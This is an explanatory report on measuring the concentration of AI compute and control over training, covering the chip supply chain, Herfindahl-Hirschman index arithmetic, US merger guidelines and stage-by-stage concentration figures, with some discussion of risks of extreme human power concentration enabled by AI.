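# Measuring the concentration of AI compute and of control over AI training

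## What is concentrated, and why it might be dangerous

The concentration of AI compute is the degree to which a few companies or states hold it. Compute means both the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. Antitrust authorities' standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all participants, which is high when a market has a few large firms and low when it has many small ones. How to interpret the index for AI is unsettled, because high scores for chip manufacturing, data centre ownership and the training of the most capable models would describe quite different situations, and there is no accepted level at which any of them becomes dangerous.

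### From chip design to a trained model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the supply chain that provides AI developers with compute. An AI chip is a high-end data centre processor suited to the huge volume of simple arithmetic that machine learning requires. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips but relies on other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. TSMC prints the most advanced circuits with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The finished chips go into servers, and the owner of a data centre connects thousands of the chips and supplies the power and cooling.

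A developer uses that hardware for a training run, one continuous use of compute to produce an AI model or change it substantially. The run produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, which anyone who has them can copy like any other file. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes chips. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A figure for a company's total compute therefore covers more than training.

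Most AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers, the very large owners of data centres. Sastry's group uses the term only for the three big cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds Meta and sometimes Oracle. The wider sense suits a study of ownership better because Meta owns a great many chips despite having no cloud division. Frontier developers are the companies or state bodies that train the most capable models of their time. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) includes both the developers with the most compute and those that compete on capability with less, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. Google is a hyperscaler with its own frontier developer, Google DeepMind, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use.

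Because chips differ in power, the common unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any collection of chips as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips. The conversion divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A developer with one million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where the speed of arithmetic is usually the limiting factor.

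### Three worries about concentration

People who object to concentration in the AI industry often mean different things by it. The most familiar concern is competition, since a company with few rivals can charge more, dictate terms and keep newcomers out. The US Department of Justice has been looking into Nvidia over concerns of this kind. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, which relays a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, describes questions about whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and a newer line of processors. If so, Nvidia would have used the scarcity of its AI chips to sell other products. The inquiry does not establish wrongdoing and may end without a lawsuit.

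Resilience is a separate concern. If a single supplier stopped delivering because of an earthquake, a war or an export ban, production could stop everywhere downstream. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which presents a public dataset of about 9,700 organisations in the industry and the links between them, treats these cascading failures as a problem distinct from market concentration. For example, suppose a court split TSMC into two equal competitors and both kept their factories in Taiwan. Buyers could make the two compete on price, and the HHI for advanced chip manufacturing would fall by about half, but a blockade of the island would still cut off supply from both.

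The gravest and most speculative worry is that a small group could gain power that nobody can check. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar notes that large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. Having to persuade that many people that the work is at least acceptable restrains an organiser, but an organisation with enough capable AI systems could do without most of them. Compute matters because every working copy of a model occupies chips, so whoever controls the chips controls how large an AI workforce anyone can field. In Hadshar's fictional scenario for the 2030s, the US president tries and fails to block a merger that would give one company control of 60% of the compute behind American AI systems, a figure chosen for the story rather than calculated.

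Hadshar also describes factors that could counteract this. Automated AI research might never produce a runaway lead, or the lead might fade soon enough for others to catch up. Strong commercial competition could keep good models available to ordinary people. Unlike the concerns about prices and supply, this one depends on a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, which current market shares cannot establish.

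The metal gallium shows how much the three can differ. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that measures concentration at each stage from minerals to models, puts China's share of the world's primary gallium at about 99%. On a competition authority's scale, that is nearly a monopoly. Yet the price of gallium hardly affects what a chip buyer pays. A 1% rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the product by θ%, where θ is the input's share of that cost, and for gallium in a chip θ is close to zero. As an illustration, if gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost and manufacturers kept using the same amount, a tenfold rise in its price would add 0.9% to the cost of the chip.

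A manufacturer that cannot get gallium at all, and has no stock or substitute, cannot make the chip at any price. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. The 99% share is therefore a serious problem for resilience, though a minor one for prices. As for unchecked power, the share lets the Chinese state restrict other countries' chip production, but gives it no control over what AI developers in those countries do with the chips they already have.

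Market share can also understate a developer's power. Hadshar points out that companies already use some models internally without releasing them. A developer that kept its best system to itself would make no sales from it, so its market share for that system would be zero, and an authority that watched only prices and sales would find nothing to object to. This may be the most alarming case for someone worried about unchecked power.

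### Withholding power and directing power

Withholding power is the ability to stop others from training AI by denying them an input. Directing power is the ability to decide what a developer trains, for what purpose, and who may use the result. Holding gallium gives withholding power but not directing power. A chip maker has a good deal of withholding power because it can refuse a sale or delay a customer's order, but it cannot choose what a model learns or who may use it.

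A chip maker also has less control over its chips once it has sold and shipped them. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA denies that it can disable its processors remotely and argues against proposals to build in that ability. NVIDIA has an obvious commercial interest in saying this, and its denial doesn't prove the claim. But if the denial is accurate, the power to withhold the chips passes to the buyer. Sastry and colleagues explain that whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging the network cable or the power supply. A cloud company that rents out its chips keeps that ability for as long as it owns them, within the limits of its contracts.

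A refusal to sell can still harm a buyer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled during 2025. At that pace, two thirds of the stock at the end of a year is new. A buyer who started the year with 15% of the stock, kept every chip and could get no more would end it with 5%.

The power to take compute away and the power to decide what to train on it often belong to different companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, which trains competing models. Anthropic decides what to run there, and xAI owns the building and the machines. Counting the site as xAI's is reasonably accurate for measuring who could take the compute away, but wrong for measuring who decides what to train on it.

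Withholding power can also lead to directing power. A supplier that denies chips to every rival and keeps training models itself decides what the most capable systems are for, because no one else is building any. Only an actor that can cut others off and also train models, or has an ally that trains them, can do this. Google comes closest among companies, since it designs its own chips, owns data centres and runs a frontier developer. States can attempt something similar by law. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, while American developers have continued to buy them. ASML has a complete monopoly on its lithography machines, which gives that market the highest possible HHI, but it trains no frontier models and so ranks well below Google on this measure.

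### What extreme concentration would mean

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, give the most explicit answer so far to the question of how much power would be too much. They use the sociologist Max Weber's notion of power, in which an actor has power to the extent that it can get the outcomes it wants even when others resist. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a situation in which AI lets one actor, or a small group, gain enough economic, political, military or ideological power to "severely disempower a majority of people". The resulting order must also sustain itself and be impossible for anyone to meaningfully contest or undo.

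The definition has three parts, and a situation has to meet all of them.

- **Acquisition.** AI has to bring the actor its power. Unequal access to hardware is one route. Another is unequal access to the best models, whether through a slow lead, a sudden leap in one laboratory, or the theft or covert capture of a system. An actor might also combine AI with advantages it already has, as a government could with its security services.
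- **Disempowerment.** The actor has to use the power against others. Stead and Hobbs have in mind coups and the corporate capture of governments, the loss of labour income on a large scale, automated surveillance and military coercion, and control over what people know and believe.
- **Entrenchment.** The new order has to last. Rulers have always depended on generals, officials and workers who could desert them, and a ruler with loyal AI systems might not.

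A share of compute is evidence about only one route to acquisition. A hyperscaler that owned half the world's AI chips but rented them all out on ordinary commercial terms would have disempowered nobody, though it might need to cancel only one contract before it could try. Entrenchment is even harder to infer from market shares, because it concerns what people could do about the situation later.

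The definition also sets a very high bar. By the time anyone could show that a majority of people had lost their power for good, it would be too late to prevent the loss. A warning has to rely on evidence from the acquisition stage, even though that evidence is partial and sometimes misleading. This need for early evidence is the best argument for measuring hardware.

### Why compute is the natural thing to measure

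AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and one could in principle measure how concentrated each of these is. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other inputs, and the same properties make it easier to measure.

Compute is detectable. The authors give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and occupy the kind of building that needs permits and a large grid connection. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 a single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic's use, some 25 times the compute of that cluster. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an observer who found the building would not know from that alone what was running in it.

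Compute is also excludable, because a chip is a physical object that does one job at a time, and a chip that one company holds is unavailable to others. Algorithms are harder to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Once a method is public, anyone can use it, so it makes no sense to measure one company's share of it.

Compute is also easy to quantify for anyone with access to the inventory, who can count the chips and look up their specifications. Outsiders have a harder time because developers rarely disclose which chips they use. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the compute that Google DeepMind used in December 2025 runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Still, there is no measure of talent as good as this, only things like citation counts.

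The last property is a concentrated supply chain. Because so few companies make advanced chips, an observer can learn a great deal from a handful of sales records. But the bottlenecks that make counting easy also give whoever controls them the power to withhold chips, and a government that used them to police AI would take that power for itself. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the risks of their own proposals.

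They also rate the trained model, which is ultimately what directing power controls, on the same four properties. Compute scores high on all four, while the model scores low on detectability and quantifiability. Measurements of compute will therefore usually be better evidence of who can withhold it than of who directs training, except where the chip owner also decides what to train.

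## How the Herfindahl-Hirschman index works

Before anyone can calculate the index, they have to choose a reference total, the whole that the shares divide up. It might be all the AI chips in the world or only those that frontier developers use. With each participant's share s in per cent, the formula is then

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four companies own all the compute in a country, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the HHI is their sum, 3,000. Some people write the shares as fractions and multiply the sum of the squares by 10,000, which gives the same number.

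A market with one participant scores 100², or 10,000, the highest possible value. The lowest possible value for n participants is 10,000/n, which occurs when their shares are equal. A market with four participants therefore can't score below 2,500, and only a market with many small participants scores near zero.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number, the number of equal participants that would produce the same score. For the four companies it is 3.3. Akimitsu credits this reading to the economist Adelman, writing in 1969. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the probability that two chips picked at random from the country's stock have the same owner, which is 30% here.

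### Fewness and inequality

The index rises when there are fewer participants and when their shares become more unequal. To separate the two effects, write the shares as fractions, so that the average share is 1/n. The variance V is the average squared distance of the shares from 1/n, so nV is the sum of those squared distances. Multiplying out the squares, and using the fact that the shares add up to 1, gives

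nV = (s₁² + … + sₙ²) − 2/n + 1/n = (s₁² + … + sₙ²) − 1/n

and therefore

HHI = 10,000 × (1/n + nV).

The average share of the four companies, 1/n, is 0.25. Their shares differ from that average by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.05. So 2,500 of the 3,000 points come from there being only four owners, and 500 come from the inequality among them. This split depends on who counts as a participant. If the country had a fifth company with almost no chips, the total would still be about 3,000, but 2,000 points would come from the number of owners and 1,000 from inequality. The total is therefore useful even when nobody knows how many tiny owners there are.

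If two companies with shares of a and b per cent merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)², or a² + 2ab + b², replaces a² + b² in the sum. A merger of the companies with 20% and 10% adds 400 points and takes the index to 3,400. A break-up lowers the index by the same formula, so splitting the 40% company in half would subtract 800 points.

### Participants who appear only as a lump

Published figures rarely list every company. Suppose a source gives company A 40% and company B 25%, and puts the remaining 35% under "others". Akimitsu's convention keeps the others in the reference total but leaves out their squared shares, which gives 1,600 + 625 = 2,225. This is a lower bound because squares are never negative. The true index would be close to 2,225 only if the others were many very small companies.

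The index also has an upper bound. If the source lists the largest companies first, none of the others can have more than B's 25%. The remaining 35% is then most concentrated if one company has 25% and another has 10%, which would bring the index to 2,950. Squaring the 35% as if it belonged to one company would give 3,450, which is impossible in this market. Leaving the 35% out of the total would overstate the index even more, at about 5,270, because A and B would appear to hold the whole market.

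Akimitsu describes the convention as conservative, which is true when the claim is that a market is highly concentrated. When the claim is that a market is not highly concentrated, the convention favors the claim, because leaving out squares lowers the index. Akimitsu's index for the use of frontier models, based on traffic through the routing platform OpenRouter, is 1,149, below the 1,800 at which American agencies call a market highly concentrated. Including the missing squares would not raise it to 1,800. The largest provider has 19% of the usage and every other provider has less than 16%, so the named providers must have at least about two thirds of the usage between them for the index to reach 1,149. Even if the remaining third were divided into the largest shares these limits allow, the index would stay below 1,700.

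### How other measures rank the same markets

There are several simpler or older alternatives to the HHI, and different measures can produce different rankings of which of two markets is more concentrated. In one hypothetical market, one company holds 50% and ten others hold 5% each. In another, four companies hold 25% each.

| Measure | One giant and ten small companies | Four equal companies | More concentrated market |
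|---|---|---|---|
| Leading share | 50% | 25% | The giant's |
| Top-four ratio | 65% | 100% | The four equals' |
| HHI | 2,750 | 2,500 | The giant's |
| Gini coefficient | 0.41 | 0 | The giant's |
| Entropy | 1.84 | 1.39 | The four equals' |

The leading share is easy to find and understand, but it doesn't show how the rest is divided among rivals. A company with 50% might face one competitor of its own size or a hundred small ones. The top-four ratio, the combined share of the four largest participants, doesn't reflect how that total is split among them. The ratio is 100% for four companies with 25% each, and also for one company with 97% and three with 1% each.

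Economists mostly use the Gini coefficient for incomes. It is zero when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when almost everyone has almost nothing. Because it measures only inequality, two equal owners and a thousand equal owners both score zero. It is also very sensitive to the number of small participants. Adding 96 companies with almost no chips to a market of four equal companies would raise the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.96 without changing the HHI.

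Entropy is the sum of each share, as a fraction, multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the minus sign dropped. A low value means high concentration. Entropy gives small participants more weight than the HHI does, so it is more sensitive to errors in the data on them, which are the poorest data on compute. If each of the giant's ten rivals turned out to be ten separate companies with 0.5% each, the effective number based on entropy would rise from 6.3 to 20, while the one based on the HHI would rise from 3.6 to 4.0.

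The HHI is the most practical of the five for incomplete data, but very different markets can have almost the same score. A market with one company at 50% and many tiny rivals scores just over 2,500, almost the same as a market of four equal companies. The difference matters to someone worried that a single actor could cut others off from compute. At an index of 1,800, the largest share could be between about 19% and 42%, so it makes sense to report that share next to the index. The basic formula also treats every participant as fully independent, although some variants adjust for part-ownership and voting power.

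### The American merger guidelines

The best-known thresholds for the HHI come from the guidelines in which the American antitrust agencies explain which mergers they are likely to challenge. The Department of Justice's *1982 Merger Guidelines* introduced them. The department called a market unconcentrated if its HHI was below 1,000, moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated above 1,800. In a highly concentrated market, it was likely to challenge a merger that raised the index by 100 points or more and might challenge one that raised it by 50 to 100.

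The thresholds of 1,000 and 1,800 had a rough empirical basis in a departmental study of firm sizes within markets, which found that they corresponded to combined market shares of about 50% and 70% for the four largest firms. Ten equal-sized firms would produce an index of 1,000, and just under six would produce 1,800. The department warned that its divisions "suggest greater precision than is possible" with the available tools, and that cases just above and just below a threshold raise similar concerns.

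It also added a separate rule for dominant companies. If the leading firm had at least 35% of the market and was about twice the size of the next, the department was likely to challenge its purchase of any firm with 1% or more. A 35% company that buys a 1% company raises the HHI by only 70 points, so the deal could pass the general test. That test was largely about collusion, and the department reasoned that a single dominant firm doesn't need to collude. This rule may be more relevant to AI than the better-known HHI thresholds, because one of the main fears about AI is that a single actor will get far ahead of everyone else.

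In 2010 the agencies raised the boundaries to 1,500 and 2,500. According to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Agencies Issue Revised Horizontal Merger Guidelines*, the new figures were closer to what the agencies did in practice. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, rises of more than 100 often warranted scrutiny between 1,500 and 2,500, as did rises of 100 to 200 above 2,500. Above 2,500, the agencies presumed that a merger would probably enhance market power if it raised the index by more than 200.

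The current lines date from 2023. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the text that it issued with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agencies presume a merger unlawful in either of two cases:

- the index after the merger is above 1,800 and the merger raises it by more than 100;
- the merged firm has more than 30% of the market and the merger raises the index by more than 100.

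The companies can rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further the figures are above the thresholds. The agencies said they returned to 1,800 because the original thresholds better reflected both the law and the risks of harm that market structure suggests. The 30% figure comes from a 1963 Supreme Court case, *Philadelphia National Bank*. The court said a 30% share clearly threatened undue concentration, but it did not try to specify the smallest share that would.

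According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the merger guidelines' emphasis changed along with the numbers. The "unifying theme" of the 2010 guidelines was that mergers should not create or strengthen market power, while the 2023 guidelines put more weight on market structure. The Service also notes that the guidelines describe enforcement policy and do not bind courts.

The 2023 guidelines stayed in place after the change of government. *The structural presumption in the 2023 US Merger Guidelines* (Wohlleben and Bernardini, 2025) describes a February 2025 memo in which the Trump administration's FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson, kept them for the sake of stability. Courts have also used them. When the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons tried to merge, their economic expert called the new thresholds "unreasonably low", but in December 2024 the court saw no reason to prefer an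 earlier edition. Mondaq's review of the third quarter of 2026, *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), still cites the 2023 guidelines as the current ones.

All these presumptions apply only to mergers, so they don't cover a company that concentrates a market by buying more chips than its rivals.

### From concentration to prices

The standard theoretical link between the HHI and market power comes from a model that the French mathematician Cournot published in 1838. In the model, several companies sell an identical product. Each decides how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and the price P settles at the level where customers will buy the total quantity Q.

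Take a company that produces q units and can make one more at a cost of c. Selling that extra unit brings in P − c, but it also lowers the market price by a small amount k, and the company loses k on each of its q units. It stops expanding when the gain and the loss are equal:

P − c = kq

Dividing both sides by P, and writing q as (q/Q) × Q, gives

(P − c)/P = (q/Q) × (kQ/P).

The left side is the company's margin, the part of the price that exceeds the cost of the last unit. On the right, q/Q is its market share s. The other factor, kQ/P, is 1/ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. So each company's margin is s/ε. To average the margins across the market, weight each by the company's share. Every term becomes s × s/ε, and the sum is

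average margin = (HHI/10,000) / ε.

If the index is 3,000 and the elasticity is 2, the average margin is 15%. The result explains why the HHI squares the shares, because larger companies have higher margins and also make more of the sales.

The equation does not show that higher concentration harms buyers. Suppose buyers take 100 − P units at price P, and two companies can each make a unit for 40. In Cournot's model, each sells 20 units at a price of 60, the HHI is 5,000 and the average margin is a third. If one company then cuts its unit cost to 10, it expands to 40 units, its rival shrinks to 10, and the price falls to 50. The HHI rises to 6,800 and the average margin to 68%, yet buyers get 50 units instead of 40, at a lower price.

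### What economists object to

This possibility is central to a critique by several economists in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019. As Akimitsu summarises it, Shapiro argued that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because a high figure can reflect efficient firms winning customers. The reason concentration rose is what matters, and it has to be judged market by market. Syverson stressed that the conclusions depend heavily on how market power is defined and measured. Berry and colleagues warned against reviving an older school of economics that inferred market power directly from concentration.

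The total used to calculate market shares can also change the result. Akimitsu cites work by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. This can happen because a chain that opens a shop in a new town gains national share while adding a competitor to that town. Akimitsu argues that the AI supply chain avoids this problem because each stage is a single step for which buyers have no substitute. This argument is persuasive for a machine that only one company makes, but less so for the use of models, where customers can often switch between providers. It also does not address Shapiro's other point, about why the leading company leads.

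The usual defence of the index is that the agencies use it as a screen to decide which mergers deserve a closer look. Wohlleben and Bernardini, who work at consulting firms, accept that the HHI leaves out much that matters to competition. But the FTC receives notice of 35 to 50 deals a week and challenges only a few a year, so it needs a quick way to sort them. Research also generally finds that harm to consumers becomes more likely as concentration increases.

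Wohlleben and Bernardini used simulations to estimate the mistakes a merger screen makes. They generated 30,000 artificial markets with four to nine firms, merged two randomly chosen firms in each and calculated the effect on prices. They counted a flagged merger that lowered prices as a false alarm, and an unflagged merger that raised prices by at least 2% as a miss. In their main model, firms sell differentiated products and compete by setting prices. They then repeated the simulation with Cournot competition.

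| Screen | False alarms, price competition | Misses, price competition | False alarms, Cournot | Misses, Cournot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidelines | 14.5% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| 2023 guidelines | 53.1% | 0.03% | 29.6% | 1.1% |
| Any rise in the HHI above 200 | 32.8% | 0% | 8.1% | 0.9% |

The false-alarm rate is the percentage of price-lowering mergers that a screen flags, and the miss rate is the percentage of mergers raising prices by 2% or more that it fails to flag. The stricter 2023 thresholds catch nearly every harmful merger, but under price competition they also flag more than half of the beneficial ones. A screen based only on the rise in the index, not its level, produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses in both models.

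The results come from simulated markets and treat higher prices as the main harm, so they are of little use for assessing withholding power or directing power, but the method of comparison is still useful. Wohlleben and Bernardini point out that flagging a harmless merger is a less serious mistake than missing a harmful one, because an agency can clear the first after a closer look but may be unable to go back to the second. The number of false alarms worth accepting therefore depends partly on how hard a miss would be to correct.

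They also found the index to be a poor guide to collusion. Firms find it easier to coordinate when they are similar in size, but the HHI is lowest when they are equal. This weakens one of the original reasons for using the index, but it matters less if the concern is a single dominant actor.

### A composite index of power

A more ambitious response to these limits is to measure other kinds of power too. The AI Power Disparity Index, which researchers proposed in 2025, would track how power shifts among groups such as technology companies, academia and civil society. It builds on the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

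The proposal breaks this relationship into parts. When a cloud company rents chips to a developer, the base of the company's power is the hardware, and its means might be a threat to end the contract. The scope is the set of decisions it can influence, such as what the developer trains, and the degree is how likely the developer is to give way. The proposal also includes the cost to each side, which for the developer would be that of refusing and finding compute elsewhere. An HHI for chip ownership measures only how concentrated the base is.

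So far the index is only a concept, with no scores. The proposal recommends settling the details with the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. It also limits the index to power that someone actually exercises over others. This restriction is awkward for compute, because a cloud company's ability to cut off a developer matters even if the company has never threatened to do so.

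Combining several kinds of power into one number is also difficult because the ranking of companies can depend on the weights, and there is no agreed way to set them. Suppose one company scores 90 out of 100 for control of hardware and 10 for influence over what others train, while another scores 50 on both. With equal weights, each gets 50. The first company leads by 58 to 50 if hardware gets 60% of the weight, but trails by 42 to 50 if hardware gets 40%. The average also doesn't show that the first company can withhold compute but has little power to direct its use, while the second has a moderate amount of both kinds of power.

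## Concentration in the supply of AI hardware

An AI chip depends on a series of separate markets, each with its own HHI. Akimitsu calculates the HHI for many of these markets on one scale, and five of his figures are for chipmaking.

| Stage | What it provides | Leading share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Programs for laying out and checking circuits | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
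| High-bandwidth memory | Fast memory that sits beside the processor | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | The joining of processor and memory into one working unit | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium | A metal for specialised semiconductors | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

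All five are above the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market, while Akimitsu's figures for cloud services and the use of AI models are below it. He concludes that concentration rises towards the raw materials and that the public debate, which is mostly about models, focuses on the wrong end of the chain. Copper mining is one exception, since it is as far upstream as anything he measures but, at 1,206, is less concentrated than cloud services.

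### How solid the figures are

Akimitsu's paper is a single-author preprint from August 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. He has published his data and code, so others can check the calculations, and he assigns each figure one of four confidence tiers. "Measured" figures come from a direct count or an official statistic, such as the US Geological Survey's country shares for gallium. "Derived" figures are calculated from measured ones. "Modelled" figures are estimates with stated assumptions, such as an industry body's shares for cobalt refining. "Proxy" figures stand in for something else. For example, he uses cloud companies' revenue in place of the hardware they have installed.

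The evidence is strongest for gallium supply, the stage furthest from a finished chip. The figures for design software, memory and packaging come from estimates by two market-research firms, TrendForce and Counterpoint Research, and these estimates can change from one quarter to the next.

Akimitsu squares only the shares of participants that a source names, so his indices are lower bounds. This makes little difference for packaging, where the index of 8,100 is TSMC's 90% share squared. The true figure could not exceed 8,200, even if one company held the remaining 10%. For design software, unnamed companies hold 26% of the market. They could add about 400 points at most, because none of them can be larger than the smallest of the three leaders.

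Memory is easier to check because three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the whole market. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a study of the industry by the intergovernmental economic organisation, names SK Hynix as the leader with over 50%. Akimitsu's 57% for the leading company contributes 3,249 points to the index, leaving 925 for two companies that together have 43% of the market. If their shares are a and b, then

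2ab = (a + b)² − (a² + b²) = 1,849 − 925 = 924,

so ab is 462. The two numbers that add up to 43 and multiply to 462 are 22 and 21, and the full calculation is

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174.

Akimitsu does not say whether Samsung or Micron has the 22% share. Three companies with equal shares would score 3,333, so about 840 of the points come from the leader's larger share.

For some stages, Akimitsu gives only the combined share of several companies, which is much less informative. Five companies make 90% of the silicon wafers used to make chips, and five supply 70% of the equipment in chip factories. He calls both stages near-chokepoints. But five wafer makers with 18% each would produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of only 1,620, and five equipment makers with 14% each would produce one of 980. The true indices might be far higher, but the combined shares aren't enough to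 show that they are.

The total used to calculate a company's share can matter more than any of these gaps. The OECD cites estimates from 2024 that TSMC had over 60% of the world's contract chip manufacturing and 90% of the contracts for the most advanced chips. TSMC's management said that 99% of the world's AI chips used its technology. Squaring the three shares gives minimum concentration indices of 3,600, 8,100 and 9,801 for the same company in the same year. The last is the most relevant to AI, but it relies on the company's own claim.

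### Nvidia's share of AI chips

Akimitsu reports that one company supplies about 86% of AI chips, but he gives no concentration index. If the 86% is right, that company alone contributes 86², or 7,396, points to the index. The other 14% would add at most 196 points, if a single rival supplied all of it, so the index must lie between 7,396 and 7,592 however the rivals divide their share.

Akimitsu attributes the 86% only to analyst estimates, so it is less clear what that figure measures. The OECD puts Nvidia's share at over 80%, but only of graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells, which excludes the custom chips that Google, Amazon and others design for themselves. These companies have mostly offered their chips through their own clouds instead of selling them, so a count of chip sales can also leave them out.

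Even when a count includes every type of chip, a share of sales value can differ widely from a share of computing capacity. Nvidia's gross margin is above 70%, according to the OECD, so much of its revenue reflects pricing power rather than the cost of the hardware. Suppose Nvidia has 86% of sales by value and its rivals charge half as much for the same capacity. The rivals' 14% of revenue then buys as much compute as 28% would at Nvidia's prices. Nvidia's share of capacity is therefore 86/(86 + 28), or about 75%, and the minimum index falls from 7,396 to about 5,700.

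According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a total capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. For Nvidia to have had 86% of all the capacity shipped that quarter, it would have had to ship more than 12 million H100-equivalents, even if Broadcom had been the only other supplier. The unit of measurement also affects the trend. The number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, but their total capacity doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

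Share by value is the better guide to Nvidia's pricing power, but share by capacity is the better guide to its power to withhold supply, because it shows how much compute would be missing if Nvidia stopped selling.

Either share can also vary widely between countries. The OECD cites an estimate for 2025 that puts Nvidia's share in China at 54% and Huawei's at 28%, which gives an index of at least 3,700. American export restrictions and China's efforts to replace foreign chips may be splitting the world market in two. If so, a global index would not describe the choices buyers have in either market.

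### Why the stages should not be averaged

The average of the five indices in the table is about 6,820. Adding a sixth stage with many suppliers and an index of 500, say the assembly of metal server racks, would lower it to about 5,770. But the supply of chips would be no more secure, because the buyer would still need memory, packaging and the other inputs.

Every AI chip depends on every stage of the supply chain, so the stage with the least capacity limits output. Suppose that each stage can supply enough for 100 chips a month and that nobody has stocks or spare capacity. If TSMC withdrew from packaging, the remaining companies could package only 10 chips a month, so the industry would produce 10. If the largest memory maker withdrew instead, the industry would produce 43. If both withdrew, it would still produce 10. The stage where the largest company has the highest share is therefore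 the most exposed to one company's decision.

The risk of accidents adds up along the chain in a similar way. If five stages each had a single supplier with an independent 2% chance of a serious stoppage in a year, the chance of at least one stoppage would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. Akimitsu cites Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), who found that natural disasters at suppliers caused large losses for their customers, mainly when the supplier made a specific input that was hard to replace.

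A stoppage at some stages of the supply chain would reduce chip output sooner than at others. Chip production uses gallium, memory and packaging services continually, but factories keep the lithography machines they have already bought. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing factories could continue for a while, and the first effect would be on plans for new ones. A stoppage in packaging would therefore reduce chip output sooner than one in lithography, even though lithography has the highest possible concentration index.

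Separate monopolies at successive stages of a supply chain can also raise prices more than a single monopoly would. The economist Spengler showed this in 1950, and Akimitsu gives it as a formal reason to measure each stage. If buyers want 100 − P units at price P and each unit costs 40 to produce, a company that controlled the whole chain would charge 70 and sell 30 units. If two monopolists split the chain and the upstream one bore the whole production cost, it would charge the downstream one 70. The downstream company would add its own margin and charge 85, and sales would fall to 15 units. A third monopolist would halve sales again. The concentration index is 10,000 at every stage in all three cases, so the difference would not show up in the indices or their average.

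A supply chain with several monopolists is arguably a better safeguard against unchecked power than one with a single owner. ASML, TSMC and the Chinese state can each obstruct production, but none of them can make an AI chip alone. A single owner of the whole chain might charge less and still have much more power over AI developers.

Indices calculated separately for each stage, such as the HHI, also do not reflect ties between stages, including shareholdings. TSMC dominates both manufacturing and packaging, so a blockade of Taiwan would disrupt both. The OECD describes growing integration, crossholdings and investment partnerships across the chain. ASML has a 24.9% stake in a Zeiss subsidiary that makes optical parts for its machines, and it has invested in the French model developer Mistral. Nvidia has bought a stake in Intel.

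### Counting companies or countries

Akimitsu counts companies for chips and countries for minerals, so the gallium and packaging indices in the table are not strictly comparable. His gallium index of 9,804 treats China as one participant. If, for example, ten Chinese producers split China's 99% share equally, the index by company would be about 980. A competition authority would call that market unconcentrated, and the ten might well compete hard on price. But if their government refused export licences, a foreign buyer would lose all ten suppliers at once.

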